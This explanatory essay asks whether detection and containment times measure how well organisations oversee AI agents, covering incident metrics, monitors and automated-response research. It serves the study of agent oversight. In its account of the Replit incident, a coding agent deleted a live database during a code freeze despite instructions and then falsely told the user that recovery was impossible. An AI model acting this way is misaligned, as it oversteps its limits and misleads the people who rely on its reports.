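# Do detection and containment times measure how well an organisation oversees its AI agents?

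## What detection and containment times measure

Time to detect and time to contain are two measures of how an organisation handles security incidents. Time to detect is the time between the start of an intrusion, or some other harmful event, and when the organisation becomes aware of it. Time to contain runs from then until the intruder can do no further harm. Security teams have reported figures like these for years, and organisations that run AI agents have begun to do the same. AI agents are AI models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. A short detection or containment time does not prove that anyone has the agents under control.

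An incident's onset is the moment when the intrusion or the agent's harmful action begins. It is often hard to establish. Rapid7's *What Is Mean Time to Detect (MTTD)?*, an explainer from a security company, notes that the first visible sign of an attack may come minutes or hours after the attack. Sometimes the evidence has gone by the time anyone looks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly review from Google's incident-response firm, describes intrusions through one stealthy backdoor that lasted 393 days on average, far longer than the 90 days for which organisations typically keep their logs. The firm's headline figure is dwell time, which Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) defines as the number of days an attacker is present before detection. For an intruder, dwell time and time to detect cover the same period.

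An incident continues after it is contained. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US standards agency NIST, separates containment from eradication (removing whatever the intruder left behind) and recovery (getting systems working again). Sources differ somewhat on where containment ends and eradication begins. The NIST guide lists disabling a breached user account under eradication, whereas Rapid7's *What Is Mean-Time-to-Contain (MTTC)?* counts disabling abused accounts and credentials as containment. Rapid7's definition makes more sense for an AI agent, because an agent without credentials usually can no longer reach the systems it was harming.

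Organisations mostly publish averages of these times, such as the mean time to detect, often abbreviated to MTTD. In Rapid7's worked example, three attempts to misuse credentials go unnoticed for 5, 11 and 9 minutes, so the mean is 8.33 minutes. The median, or middle value, is 9 minutes. When the times are this similar, it makes little difference whether an organisation reports the mean or the median.

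Real incident times are much more skewed. Suppose an organisation finds five intrusions after 2, 4, 5, 9 and 400 days. The mean is 84 days, which is far from all five values. The median is 5 days, and it would still be 5 if the longest intrusion had lasted 40 days or 4,000. Mandiant's 2024 cases are similarly skewed. The median dwell time was 11 days, 45.1% of the intrusions were discovered within a week, and 7.0% took between one and five years to discover. This partly explains why published figures can differ so much. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days, while IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives a mean of 241 days. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* puts the mean in IBM's next report at 247 days. But IBM's figures also include containment time and come from different companies, so they aren't directly comparable with Mandiant's.

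### Which event stops the clock

In an invented example, a company has an AI agent tidying up its customer records, and at 09:00 the agent starts deleting records it should have kept. The company also runs a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that checks what agents do and raises alerts. The monitor raises an alert at 09:25, but nobody is watching the queue, and a person first reads the alert at 10:10. She can't tell whether the deletions were part of the job, so she asks around, and the company declares an incident at 14:00. At 14:20 an engineer revokes the agent's credentials and the deletions stop.

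Detection took 25 minutes if it ends with the alert, 70 minutes if it ends when a person reads the alert, and five hours if it ends when an incident is declared. A company could report any of these figures in good faith. Dash0, which sells monitoring software, ends detection time at the first alert and counts the wait for a human separately. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a chapter by a Microsoft Azure manager on site reliability engineering (keeping large online services running), ends it when the incident is "visible to an operator", which could mean 09:25 or 10:10 depending on whether an unread alert counts as visible. The chapter also starts detection time at a different point, when customers could first see the impact. Rapid7 warns against treating alert time as detection time, because an alert can fire well before anyone understands it. The NIST guide treats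 declaring an incident as a separate step, after analysts have compared the event with the organisation's criteria.

The choice affects time to contain as well:

| Event that counts as detection | Time to detect | Time to contain |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert (09:25) | 25 minutes | 4 hours 55 minutes |
| A person reads the alert (10:10) | 1 hour 10 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| The company declares an incident (14:00) | 5 hours | 20 minutes |

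Every row adds up to 5 hours 20 minutes, so moving the point of detection only shifts time from one column to the other. The total is wrong, however, when an organisation mixes rows. If its monitoring team reports the 25 minutes and its response team reports the 20, each figure is correct by that team's definition, but together they come to 45 minutes and leave out 4 hours 35 minutes of deletions. TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them* avoids this by counting time to detect as part of time to contain. By that definition, the company took 5 hours 20 minutes to contain the incident, wherever it places the point of detection.

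Another fix is to record when each event happened and let readers calculate the intervals. The STIX Project's standard format for exchanging data on security incidents has separate fields for the first malicious action, the discovery, the official opening of the incident, containment and restoration. It has no field for an alert that nobody has read yet, so the 45 minutes in the queue would still not be recorded.

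Of the candidates, 10:10 fits the ordinary meaning of detection best, because an organisation isn't aware of something that sits unread in a queue. Detection has that meaning from here on, so the time to detect is 70 minutes and the time to contain is 4 hours 10 minutes. Laws that set deadlines for companies to report incidents also have to specify a moment. The definition works less well when containment is automatic. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security tools contain some incidents automatically, for example by halting an infected program. If the monitor had automatically suspended the agent at 09:25, containment would have come 45 minutes before detection.

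### What oversight of agents consists of

A monitor reads trajectories, each of which is the full record of one agent's steps on one task. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as a sequence of steps, s₁ to sₙ, in which s_r is the first harmful step and s_d is the step at which a monitor first raises a flag. The delay is s_d − s_r, measured in steps instead of minutes. Some monitors read the trajectory while the agent is still working. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems of this kind, which track an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or pass the case to a person. Other monitors read the trajectory afterwards, as OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents does, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*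 (2026).

Oversight capability is the ability to see what agents do, recognise harmful actions, and stop them in time. It has four parts, and an organisation can be good at some and bad at others. Coverage is the share of agent activity that the organisation monitors. Recall is the share of real incidents in that monitored activity that it detects. Timeliness is whether it detects them soon enough to act. The last part is the power to stop an agent, which requires a person or program with both the ability and the permission to cut it off.

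In a hypothetical year, an organisation's agents cause 100 harmful incidents. The monitor covers 80% of agent activity, so if incidents are spread evenly, 80 of them occur in activity it covers. The organisation detects 40 of those 80, including 30 early enough to prevent some of the harm, and it stops the agent in 27 of those 30. The joint early-detection rate is the share of all incidents, detected or missed, that the organisation detects early enough to intervene, here 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30%. Felicia and colleagues calculate it as recall times the share of detections that are early. They omit coverage because the monitor has access to every trajectory in their tests.

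The organisation can calculate its time to detect only from the 40 incidents it found. A median of two minutes would be good news about timeliness, but it wouldn't show whether the organisation had missed 6 other incidents, 60 or 600. Missing the hard cases can even improve the figure. If the organisation with the five intrusions had never found the one that lasted 400 days, its mean would have been 5 days instead of 84.

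Rapid7 lists gaps in visibility among the things that raise MTTD, which is right for incidents that are eventually discovered, because the gaps delay discovery. But the average leaves out incidents that are never discovered. AI tools that staff use without approval are an obvious place for such incidents. In IBM's survey, 11% of breached organisations did not know whether they had had a security incident involving these tools.

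Even as a measure of timeliness, time to detect has to be compared with how quickly the harm happens. Detecting an incident in seventy minutes is fine if the harm takes a day to build up, but useless if the harm is over in a minute. Time to contain comes closer to measuring the power to stop an agent, but it also covers only the incidents that somebody found, and revoking credentials quickly does not restore deleted records.

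High recall and speed are also easy to achieve if an organisation ignores false alarms. A monitor that flags every trajectory at its first step catches every harmful case without delay. But its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, is 100%, and no team could read all the alerts. In practice, too many false alarms slow the response because analysts have to check each one before they act.

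### How an agent incident differs from an intrusion

Security teams developed these measures for intruders, who have no right to be in the system, whereas an agent usually does. Nelson and colleagues use the definition of an incident from US federal law, which covers anything that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or that violates the law or the organisation's security or acceptable-use policies. An agent that deletes the wrong database with credentials its owner gave it does not clearly fit the phrase "without lawful authority". Whether the deletion counts as an incident may depend on whether a policy forbade it, so an organisation's incident count depends partly on what its written policies forbid.

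Authorisation also makes detection harder because there is no stolen password or strange login to notice. The monitor has to judge whether a permitted action belongs to the task. Felicia and colleagues define a rogue agent as one whose actions depart from its authorised task in ways that cause or risk harm. Their opening case is a coding assistant that wiped a startup's production database in July 2025 during a migration meant to be routine, and whose actions looked harmless until the data was gone.

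Agents are also fast. Intrusion figures are given in days, but the trajectories in *StepShield* average about 13 steps, which an agent taking ten seconds per step would finish in a little over two minutes. At that pace, the agent in the invented incident could have finished more than ten such tasks before the monitor raised its alert. Felicia and colleagues count a detection as early if it comes within three steps of the first harmful one, or half a minute at the same pace.

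The mean time to detect also depends on how an organisation counts incidents that involve many copies of one agent. An organisation may run hundreds of copies, and a bad instruction can make them all go wrong together. If 200 copies make the same mistake, the organisation might notice after one minute, then take ten days to notice an unrelated incident in the same month. The mean time to detect for that month is 73 minutes if each copy counts as a separate incident, but five days if the 200 count as one.

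An agent incident doesn't need an attacker either. Attackers can hijack an agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a document it reads, but an agent can also misunderstand what someone wanted. Partnership on AI stresses that agents act directly on the world, and lists payments, deletions and sent messages among their irreversible actions. Mandiant counts ransom notes among the ways organisations learn of an intrusion, but an organisation gets no such notice when an agent misunderstands its task.

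Agent incidents should be easier to time than intrusions in one respect, because an investigator can look for the step where things went wrong if the organisation has kept complete trajectories. Intruders often make this impossible, because the more sophisticated ones clear the system logs, as Mandiant reports.

### Three views

One view is that speed is the right measure because damage grows for as long as an incident runs. Nelson and colleagues urge organisations to find incidents early for this reason, and IBM reports lower average costs for breaches that companies identified and contained within 200 days. A second view is that averages of incident durations carry little information. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report published by Google, Davidovič uses simulations and statistical analysis to argue that they are "poorly suited for decision making". A third view is that speed becomes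 meaningful when testers measure it on planted incidents, whose number and start times they know in advance. *StepShield* is built on this idea, and Mandiant's advice to time security teams against realistic mock attacks is similar.

The disagreement is partly about facts. One question is how many incidents nobody finds, and how they would change the averages. Another is whether breach times fall because defenders have got better or because attackers have started announcing themselves sooner. A third is what staff do to the figures once managers turn them into targets. The last is whether anyone outside the organisations involved in the AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 knows when the harm began and when somebody noticed it.

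## The case that speed is the right measure

People who treat speed as the right measure see security as a race. An intruder needs time to do harm, and the defenders need time to notice and respond. Winn Schwartau, a security writer and consultant, turned this into a formula, which he recalled in Times Higher Education working out on bar napkins in Warsaw while his hosts were five hours late. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, presented the approach to practitioners and vendors. A defence works if

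P > D + R

Here P is protection time, or how long the defences delay someone trying to get past them. D is detection time and R is reaction time, which correspond roughly to the time to detect and the time to contain.

Suppose an intruder with a stolen password needs 30 minutes to reach the customer database. The security team notices after 25 minutes and takes another 10 to cut off access. Detection and response together (D + R) take 35 minutes, so the intruder has access to the database for five minutes, even though the team noticed before the intruder got there. The team could have prevented this by detecting the intruder six minutes sooner, responding six minutes faster, or adding an obstacle that delayed the intruder by six minutes.

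This is a better argument for speed than "faster is better", because P gives the defenders' times something to be compared with.

Nobody knows P, the time that protection will hold, for a computer network. A vault maker can test how long a given torch takes to burn through the door. Schwartau argues that no such test exists for a firewall, because networks change constantly, people misconfigure them and new flaws appear every day. He therefore sets P to zero and calls detection time plus reaction time (D + R) the exposure time. In his example, a detection system spots the attack in 10 seconds, the alert takes two minutes to reach someone, that person takes five minutes to get to a keyboard, and the fix takes two more. The exposure time is 9 minutes 10 seconds, and managers can ask how much damage an intruder could do in that time. The advantage of this approach is that an organisation can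 measure D and R in a drill without knowing anything about its next attacker.

But if P is set to zero, every defence fails the inequality, because D + R is always more than zero. That leaves the advice to be quicker, without a standard for how quick is quick enough.

### The race as a game

*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) puts P back and models the race as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer system. The attacker launches an attack every t_A, and each attack takes time p to succeed. The defender checks the system every t_D. If a check starts after an attack has succeeded, the defender detects the attack after time d and then needs time r to reset the system. Both sides want to control the system for as much of the time as possible, and each move has a cost for the side that makes it.

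If the defender checks often enough (t_D ≤ t_A − p − d − r), the share of time the defender is in control is

(t_A − t_D/2 − d − r) / t_A

The term t_D/2 is the average wait for the next check. With an attack every 60 hours, a check every 20 hours, p = 3, d = 10 and r = 1, the defender is in control 65% of the time. Cutting d from 10 hours to 5 raises that to 73%. Doubling p doesn't change the percentage, because stronger protection delays each takeover but doesn't shorten it.

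The result is very different for a defender who rarely checks (t_D ≥ t_A + p + d + r). The share is then (t_A + 2p) / 2t_D, which does not contain d or r. With a check every 100 hours, the defender in the example is in control 33% of the time, however quickly each check works, because the attacker retakes the system long before the next one. Farhang and Grossklags conclude that such a defender should invest only in protection. But their d leaves out the wait for the next check. Time to detect, as organisations normally measure it, includes that wait and would be long for this defender, so the result doesn't really count against it.

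A more serious limitation is that every check in the model that begins after a successful attack finds it. Farhang and Grossklags leave missed attacks to future work, so the model shows the value of speed only for a defender with perfect recall.

They also looked for real values of p, d and r in a public database of 5,856 disclosed breaches, and found very few. Of 1,795 hacking and malware incidents, 150 had an exact discovery time, averaging 198 days, and only five had an exact time for the data leaving. Four of those five also had an exact discovery time, and in all four the data left before the breach was discovered, so even an instant reaction would have come too late. Four cases are weak evidence, and they come from a collection of breaches that became public, which will tend to leave out attacks that defenders stopped in time.

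### Dwell time and the 1-10-60 rule

Security practitioners usually make the case without the algebra. Villadiego argues in *Why 'Attacker Dwell Time' Is the Only Security Metric That Really Matters* that ransomware groups used to encrypt whatever they could reach immediately, but now often spend weeks gaining privileges and locating backups first. Each extra day lets them do more damage when they finally encrypt. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Incident Response and the Need for Speed* (2021), first published on the security company Vectra's site, adds that slower attacks earn attackers a lower return. It also claims that the speed of detection and response is the only thing a targeted organisation controls.

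That last claim is too strong, because an organisation also decides which accounts can reach its backups, and that decision changes P. Villadiego runs a security company, so both arguments come from firms with something to sell. Still, the point about weeks of preparation is a good one, because it explains why finding an intruder on day 3 could be worth much more than finding them on day 30.

The security company CrowdStrike thinks dwell time is too crude because it shows how well organisations notice intruders but gives them little idea what to improve (*Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”*, 2021). It prefers breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first foothold to other systems in the network. Breakout time is in effect an estimate of P based on what attackers actually do.

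CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) uses breakout time to justify a fixed target, the 1-10-60 rule: one minute to detect an intrusion, ten minutes to investigate it and an hour to remediate it. The company had reported an average breakout time of 1 hour 58 minutes the year before. Even if the three stages run one after another, they total 71 minutes, which is 47 minutes less than that average.

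Most organisations fell far short of this. In a 2019 CrowdStrike survey, reported in MSSP Alert's *Organizations Need to Address “Breakout Time” CrowdStrike Report Says*, the whole process took 162 hours on average. Even so, according to CrowdStrike, many organisations use the rule as a performance indicator, some write it into contracts with outside security providers, and some insurers have experimented with it. The US defence act for 2021 also required the Department of Defense to assess "speed-based metrics" for its security teams.

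A fixed target can become outdated because P keeps changing. CrowdStrike's average breakout time rose to about nine hours in 2019, largely because many less skilled criminals had become active, then fell to two and a half hours in the first part of 2021. For criminal groups alone, the average was around 90 minutes in 2021 and 29 minutes in 2025, when the fastest case took 27 seconds (CrowdStrike, 2026). The hour that the rule allows for remediation is now about twice the average criminal breakout time. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes, when a team following the rule could still have been investigating.

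CrowdStrike warned from the start that the 1-10-60 rule might not be enough against the quickest attackers, such as Russian state groups, and advised teams to adjust the target to their likely opponent. That is sensible, but it makes a team's score hard to interpret without knowing which attackers the team faces.

Mandiant has found an even sharper change in ransomware attacks. In many of them, one group breaks in and then passes the access to another, which does the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware, or a tunnel for it, during the initial infection. In 2022, a defender who saw a routine malware alert typically had hours before a more dangerous group took over. Kutscher now advises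 treating such alerts as urgent.

P is longer than 22 seconds, because the second group still has to find and encrypt something worth a ransom. But the period in which a minor clean-up would have been enough has almost disappeared. This is probably the best recent evidence that slow defenders are worse off than they were. It also suggests that faster analysts won't be enough on their own, because nobody can read, understand and act on an alert in 22 seconds.

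### Whether faster containment saves money

The main statistical support for using speed as the measure comes from IBM's yearly survey of breached organisations. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations and puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). SecureWorld reports that breaches identified and contained in under 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, while longer ones cost $5.65 million, a difference of $1.33 million or 31%. It attributes the difference "almost entirely" to how fast the organisation found and closed the security gap. Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, says in the company's announcement that a long delay between discovery and remediation adds directly to the cost.

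Speed probably makes some difference to cost. But sorting breaches by length can't show how much of the $1.33 million is due to speed, because some breaches are both harder to contain and more expensive for other reasons. For example, Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means* relays IBM's finding that breaches that came through a supplier tied for the longest duration, at 258 days, and that supplier or partner involvement raised costs more than any of the other 29 factors in the analysis.

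If every simple breach took 150 days and every supplier breach took 300, and they cost $4.32 million and $5.65 million respectively whatever the security team did, IBM's two averages would be the same as those it reported. Yet a team that managed to contain a supplier breach in 190 days would still pay $5.65 million.

Some of the costs also grow with time because of how IBM counts them. An older edition of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* explains the method, activity-based costing, which assigns a cost to each activity, such as detection, escalation or notification, according to how much of it the organisation used. An investigation that runs for 300 days will generally use more staff time than one that runs for 100, even if the attacker left on the first day. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* attributes the record average cost to higher detection, escalation and lost-business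 costs, which make up about 63% of the total by SecureWorld's figures.

An organisation that finished sooner would save some of that money, but the saving would be on the investigation. It doesn't show whether speed stopped the attacker from taking more, which is what Schwartau's inequality is about.

Average costs for breaches shorter and longer than 200 days can't show the "200-day cost cliff" that SecureWorld also describes, because they would look much the same if costs rose steadily with every extra week. Since 2025, the mean duration has risen by six days, or about 2.5%, while the average cost has risen by 12%, which fits poorly with the idea that breach cost depends mainly on speed. A more convincing study would compare similar breaches in which one team was slower for an unrelated reason, such as an alert that arrived on a public holiday.

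### Agents that can do the harm in seconds

For an AI agent, P is the time between the start of a harmful action and the point where nobody can prevent or undo the harm. It varies enormously with the action. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Speed helps in a case like that, because fewer people have the chance to copy the data if it is exposed for five minutes instead of two hours.

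Fast detection may not help when an agent deletes data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. A delete command can finish in seconds. If the data is then gone for good, P is close to zero, so a team that detects the deletion in one minute is no better off than one that takes an hour, and only a check before the command runs would help.

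The deletion turned out to be reversible, although it has become a standard example of irreversible harm by an agent. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway, and LatestLY reproduces his post saying that the rollback had worked. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. So P was near zero for the deletion, but much longer for permanent loss. Lemkin, who was responsible for the database, didn't know at first that the data could be recovered, partly because he believed the agent. Other organisations could easily make the opposite mistake and find out too late that a backup doesn't work.

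Fortune reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. These changes raise P, in Schwartau's terms, by putting live data out of the agent's reach or making mistakes easier to undo, but they don't make detection faster.

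If an agent has to wait for approval before it executes a command, the harm can't begin until the check is over. A check that takes 50 seconds therefore protects the database as well as one that takes five, though it is more annoying. For the actions where a delayed response would do the most harm, recall (the share of dangerous commands the check recognises) and the false-positive rate (how often it blocks harmless ones) are better measures than speed.

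Partnership on AI takes a similar position in its argument for real-time failure detection. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether they are reversible, and what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that summarises documents needs little monitoring, but one that handles financial data, chooses its own tools and remembers things between sessions needs a lot more, because its failures are more serious and can build up over several steps. No single check catches everything, so Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it, and across the whole sequence of steps. It also concedes that monitoring can cost as much as running the agents, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures.

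Srikumar, who also worked on the Partnership on AI report, and Nguyen think the need has grown since. They say that the share of agents' tools that can act directly, for instance by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They also argue against restricting agents instead of watching them, saying that restrictions only work against failures someone predicted. This seems right, but it supports doing both, and restrictions are still the safer choice for a failure as predictable as deleting the wrong database.

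### How fast an automatic response can be

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) measured how quickly software can respond to an agent's mistakes. Their system, also named AIR, uses rules written in plain language. Each rule names a tool, describes what counts as an incident and sets out how to respond. Each time the agent uses that tool, AIR has the agent check whether an incident has happened. If so, the agent follows the rule's instructions to contain the problem and repair what it can, then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

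They tested AIR on agents that wrote code, carried out household tasks in a simulation, or used a web browser. All of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. The times are in seconds:

| Type of agent | Agent's own running time | Checking for an incident | Containment and recovery | Writing the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Household simulation | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
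| Web browser | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

Checking, containment and recovery together took between 17 and 38 seconds, well within the limits of the 1-10-60 rule. Xiao and colleagues warn that these times aren't comparable with dwell time, such as Mandiant's 14 days, or with the usual times to identify and contain a breach. Those figures cover a whole breach, often over days or months, while AIR's cover a single step. AIR also starts timing when a rule triggers a check, so its figures leave out any period when nobody is looking, which can be most of the dwell time in a real intrusion.

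AIR also had favourable conditions. It detected more than 90% of the incidents, but the researchers had written its rules from the test sets' own lists of risks. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from a few examples and nobody corrected them, AIR detected about 85% of incidents for the code agent, 96% for the household agent and 89% for the browser agent.

The file deletions are the clearest example of harm that speed couldn't undo. The code agent deleted sensitive files in eight test tasks. AIR detected all eight deletions but couldn't restore any of the files, because its check ran only after the command had finished. Xiao and colleagues judged these cases by whether the new rule would stop a similar deletion next time, and in all eight it did. Unlike the original check, that rule examines the agent's plan and blocks the action before any tool runs.

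Checking after every relevant step also slows down harmless work. With AIR running, safe household tasks took 44% longer and safe browser tasks 40% longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest reserving the full check for code that matches a risky pattern, such as a command to remove a file, or having a smaller, faster model run the checks in parallel.

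## The case that average incident durations carry little information

An organisation that wants to know whether it is handling incidents faster usually compares this year's average duration with last year's. Reliability engineers have done this for years with MTTR, the mean time to resolve an incident. Some of them now think the comparison is close to worthless, because the average can change a lot even when nobody has become faster or slower.

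### Looking for an improvement that is really there

In 2021, Davidovič, a Google engineer, tested whether a known improvement in incident durations would show up in their average. He drew two random sets from a company's real incident durations, left one unchanged, and shortened every duration in the other by a fixed percentage, as if the company had bought a product that always works. He then compared the two averages, repeating the process many times with fresh random draws (a Monte Carlo simulation) to see how often the comparison gave the right answer.

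He did this for three companies, which he called A, B and C. The incident researcher Nash (2022) gives the sizes of the datasets in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*. Company A had 798 incidents (173 in 2019), company B had 350 (103 in 2019) and company C had 2,186 (609 in 2019).

Every incident in the second set was shorter, so its average should have been lower, but *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) reports that it was higher about a third of the time. Nash got the same result when she repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies in the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection of software failure reports that she started.

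False improvements are just as common. Suppose one set's durations are cut by 10%, as in Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*. The shortened set looks slower whenever the untouched set's average is less than 90% of the shortened set's original average. In those same cases, someone comparing the two sets without the cut would see an improvement of more than 10%. So if a real 10% improvement looks like a decline a third of the time, an organisation that changes nothing will see an "improvement" of more than 10% a third of the time.

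A toy example in Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a blog post on software failures, shows how convincing a false trend can look. It draws the durations of 25 incidents a month from a fixed distribution with a true mean of 15 minutes. The average is below five minutes in the first two months, jumps to about 12 in the third, drifts back below five by the eighth, and rises sharply in the twelfth. A manager could easily find a reason for each of these changes, although they are all due to chance.

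The security news site CSO reports a stronger claim from the VOID's 2022 report, that a 10% cut in incident durations produced no reliable fall in the average regardless of sample size. That can't be right in general, because averages get steadier as samples grow. This fits Nash's own results, in which the one company with thousands of incidents came closest to showing the true 10% cut, though even its average was sometimes wrong.

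### How many incidents it would take

A common model for times as skewed as incident durations is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Its spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of those logarithms. If σ is 1.5 and the median incident lasts an hour, about two-thirds of incidents last between 13 minutes and four and a half hours. *When the Clock Starts Ticking*, a personal modelling project by Lefler, uses the same σ for recovery from cyber incidents.

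For a log-normal distribution,

standard deviation / mean = √(e^(σ²) − 1)

which is about 2.9 when σ is 1.5. The standard error, roughly how far an average typically lands from the true value by luck, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of incidents. With 12 incidents a year it is 2.9/√12, or 84% of the mean. If the true mean is five hours, the standard error is more than four hours.

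Now suppose the organisation becomes 10% faster and wants the difference between two periods to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. The number of incidents it needs in each period is

n = 2 × (2 × 2.913 / 0.10)² ≈ 6,800

The formula begins with a 2 because luck affects both averages. At 12 incidents a year, each period would have to last more than 500 years. Even with 6,800 incidents in each period, a real 10% improvement would pass the threshold only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about twice as many incidents.

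Comparing the logarithms of the durations is much more efficient, because a 100-hour incident no longer dominates the result. A 10% improvement lowers every logarithm by 0.105, so n = 2 × (2 × 1.5 / 0.105)², or about 1,600. Medians fall in between:

| What the organisation compares | Incidents needed in each period to see a 10% improvement |
|---|---|
| Means | about 6,800 |
| Medians | about 2,500 |
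| Logarithms | about 1,600 |

Repair times for power lines show a similar pattern. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system* (2022) models them as log-normal and finds that, with fewer than 30 repairs, the mean is uncertain by more than a factor of two. A measure based on the geometric mean, which is the average of the logarithms turned back into a duration, stays within a factor of two with as few as 17 repairs. The drawback is that halving a 100-hour incident lowers the geometric mean by as much as halving a one-minute incident, although the first saves 50 hours and the second 30 seconds.

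A single incident can also determine how two groups compare. In *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports*, Bunschoten (2025) sorted 258 Google incidents by whether they followed soon after their cause or much later. The mean repair times were close, at 27.8 hours for the first group and 24.5 for the second, but the second group included one incident of 1,063 hours. Without the longest incident in each group, the means were 25.1 and 11.7 hours.

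These calculations probably understate how many incidents security teams would need. A log-normal distribution with the same median and long tail as Mandiant's 2024 dwell times has a σ of about 2.4. With that σ, a team would need more than 200,000 intrusions in each period to compare means.

Surfing Complexity goes further and argues that trends in the average convey no useful information, because incident durations follow a power law, which has an even heavier tail than the log-normal. In its toy example the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite, so the formula above doesn't apply and collecting more incidents improves the estimate very slowly. But the blogger chose that tail to give a mean of 15 minutes, and says the post offers no evidence that real incidents behave this way. The critique doesn't depend on such an extreme assumption, since even a log-normal requires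 more incidents than most organisations can collect.

Another problem would remain even with more data. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) argues that as a system becomes more reliable, its remaining failures are stranger and take longer to work out. If a company has eight easy incidents of ten minutes and four hard ones of ten hours, the mean duration is about three and a half hours. Preventing all the easy ones would raise the mean to ten hours, although nothing would have got worse.

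### Whether longer incidents are worse

Nash also argues that an incident's duration is a poor indicator of its severity. About 7,000 of the incidents she studied had severity labels from companies' status pages, and she found no correlation between severity and duration, apart from tiny effects at two companies. She mentions an incident at the video company Wistia that lasted 116 hours and consisted of updating some logs.

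Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had 591 incidents in 2025 after Surfing Complexity excluded billing problems and incidents without a clear duration. The longest minor incident lasted about 18 days, the longest major one about 6 days, and the longest critical one 7 hours 40 minutes.

A critical outage can do more harm the longer it lasts, even if incident length and severity are uncorrelated. Companies presumably put everyone available on a critical outage and let a minor fault wait. Verica quotes Nash as saying that some people had expected severe incidents to be shorter for this reason. If severe incidents do more harm per hour but companies fix them faster, the two effects could cancel out and leave no correlation between length and severity.

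The finding does count against using average duration to measure harm. The Replit agent deleted a live database in seconds, while another agent could spend a week mislabelling files that nobody uses. The second incident would add far more to the average despite doing much less harm.

### Which replies work

The critique has persuaded many reliability engineers, but MTTR is still in use. In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), recorded at a conference for reliability engineers, Alexander and Byrum complain that a keynote had just brought it back. Byrum says he sends executives Davidovič's report to explain why they should stop using MTTR.

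The usual reply is to use a median or another percentile instead of the mean. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, a page from the software company's handbook, defines "MTTR" as the median over the past 30 days, with a target of under 30 minutes. Nash objects that medians don't reliably reveal improvements either, and the table supports her objection for any organisation without thousands of incidents. Higher percentiles don't solve the problem when incidents are few, because with 12 incidents, for example, the 90th percentile depends on the one or two longest.

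The median also says little about what the people affected go through. Brooker (2026) points out that long outages affect more people, so customers experience an average weighted towards them:

½ × (mean + variance / mean)

With σ at 1.5 and a mean outage of 60 minutes, the median outage lasts about 20 minutes, but a customer who runs into an outage at a random moment waits an average of four and three-quarter hours for it to end. A company could therefore meet GitLab's 30-minute target while a few very long outages caused most of the waiting.

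GitLab partly deals with this by also counting incidents that last more than 60 minutes and tracking the share of serious ones that it mitigates within 30. These measures are better than the median alone, because a threshold can reflect how quickly harm happens and the count keeps long incidents visible. They still depend on the timestamps, though. If nobody has recorded when customers first felt the impact, GitLab measures from when someone declares the incident, which leaves out any earlier delay. People could also change timestamps deliberately, which is a separate problem.

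Timing each stage separately works better. O'Reilly's chapter describes how Microsoft Azure measured the time to detect a problem, bring in the right engineers, find a fix and mitigate the harm. Suppose a new monitor cuts detection from 20 minutes to 10 in incidents that last five hours. The whole incident becomes only 3% shorter, and even a comparison of logarithms would need roughly 16,000 incidents in each period to show it. If detection times also have a σ of 1.5, 38 incidents in each period would be enough to show that detection time has halved. This works because the change is large relative to the stage it affects, so it won't help a team looking for a 10% improvement in detection.

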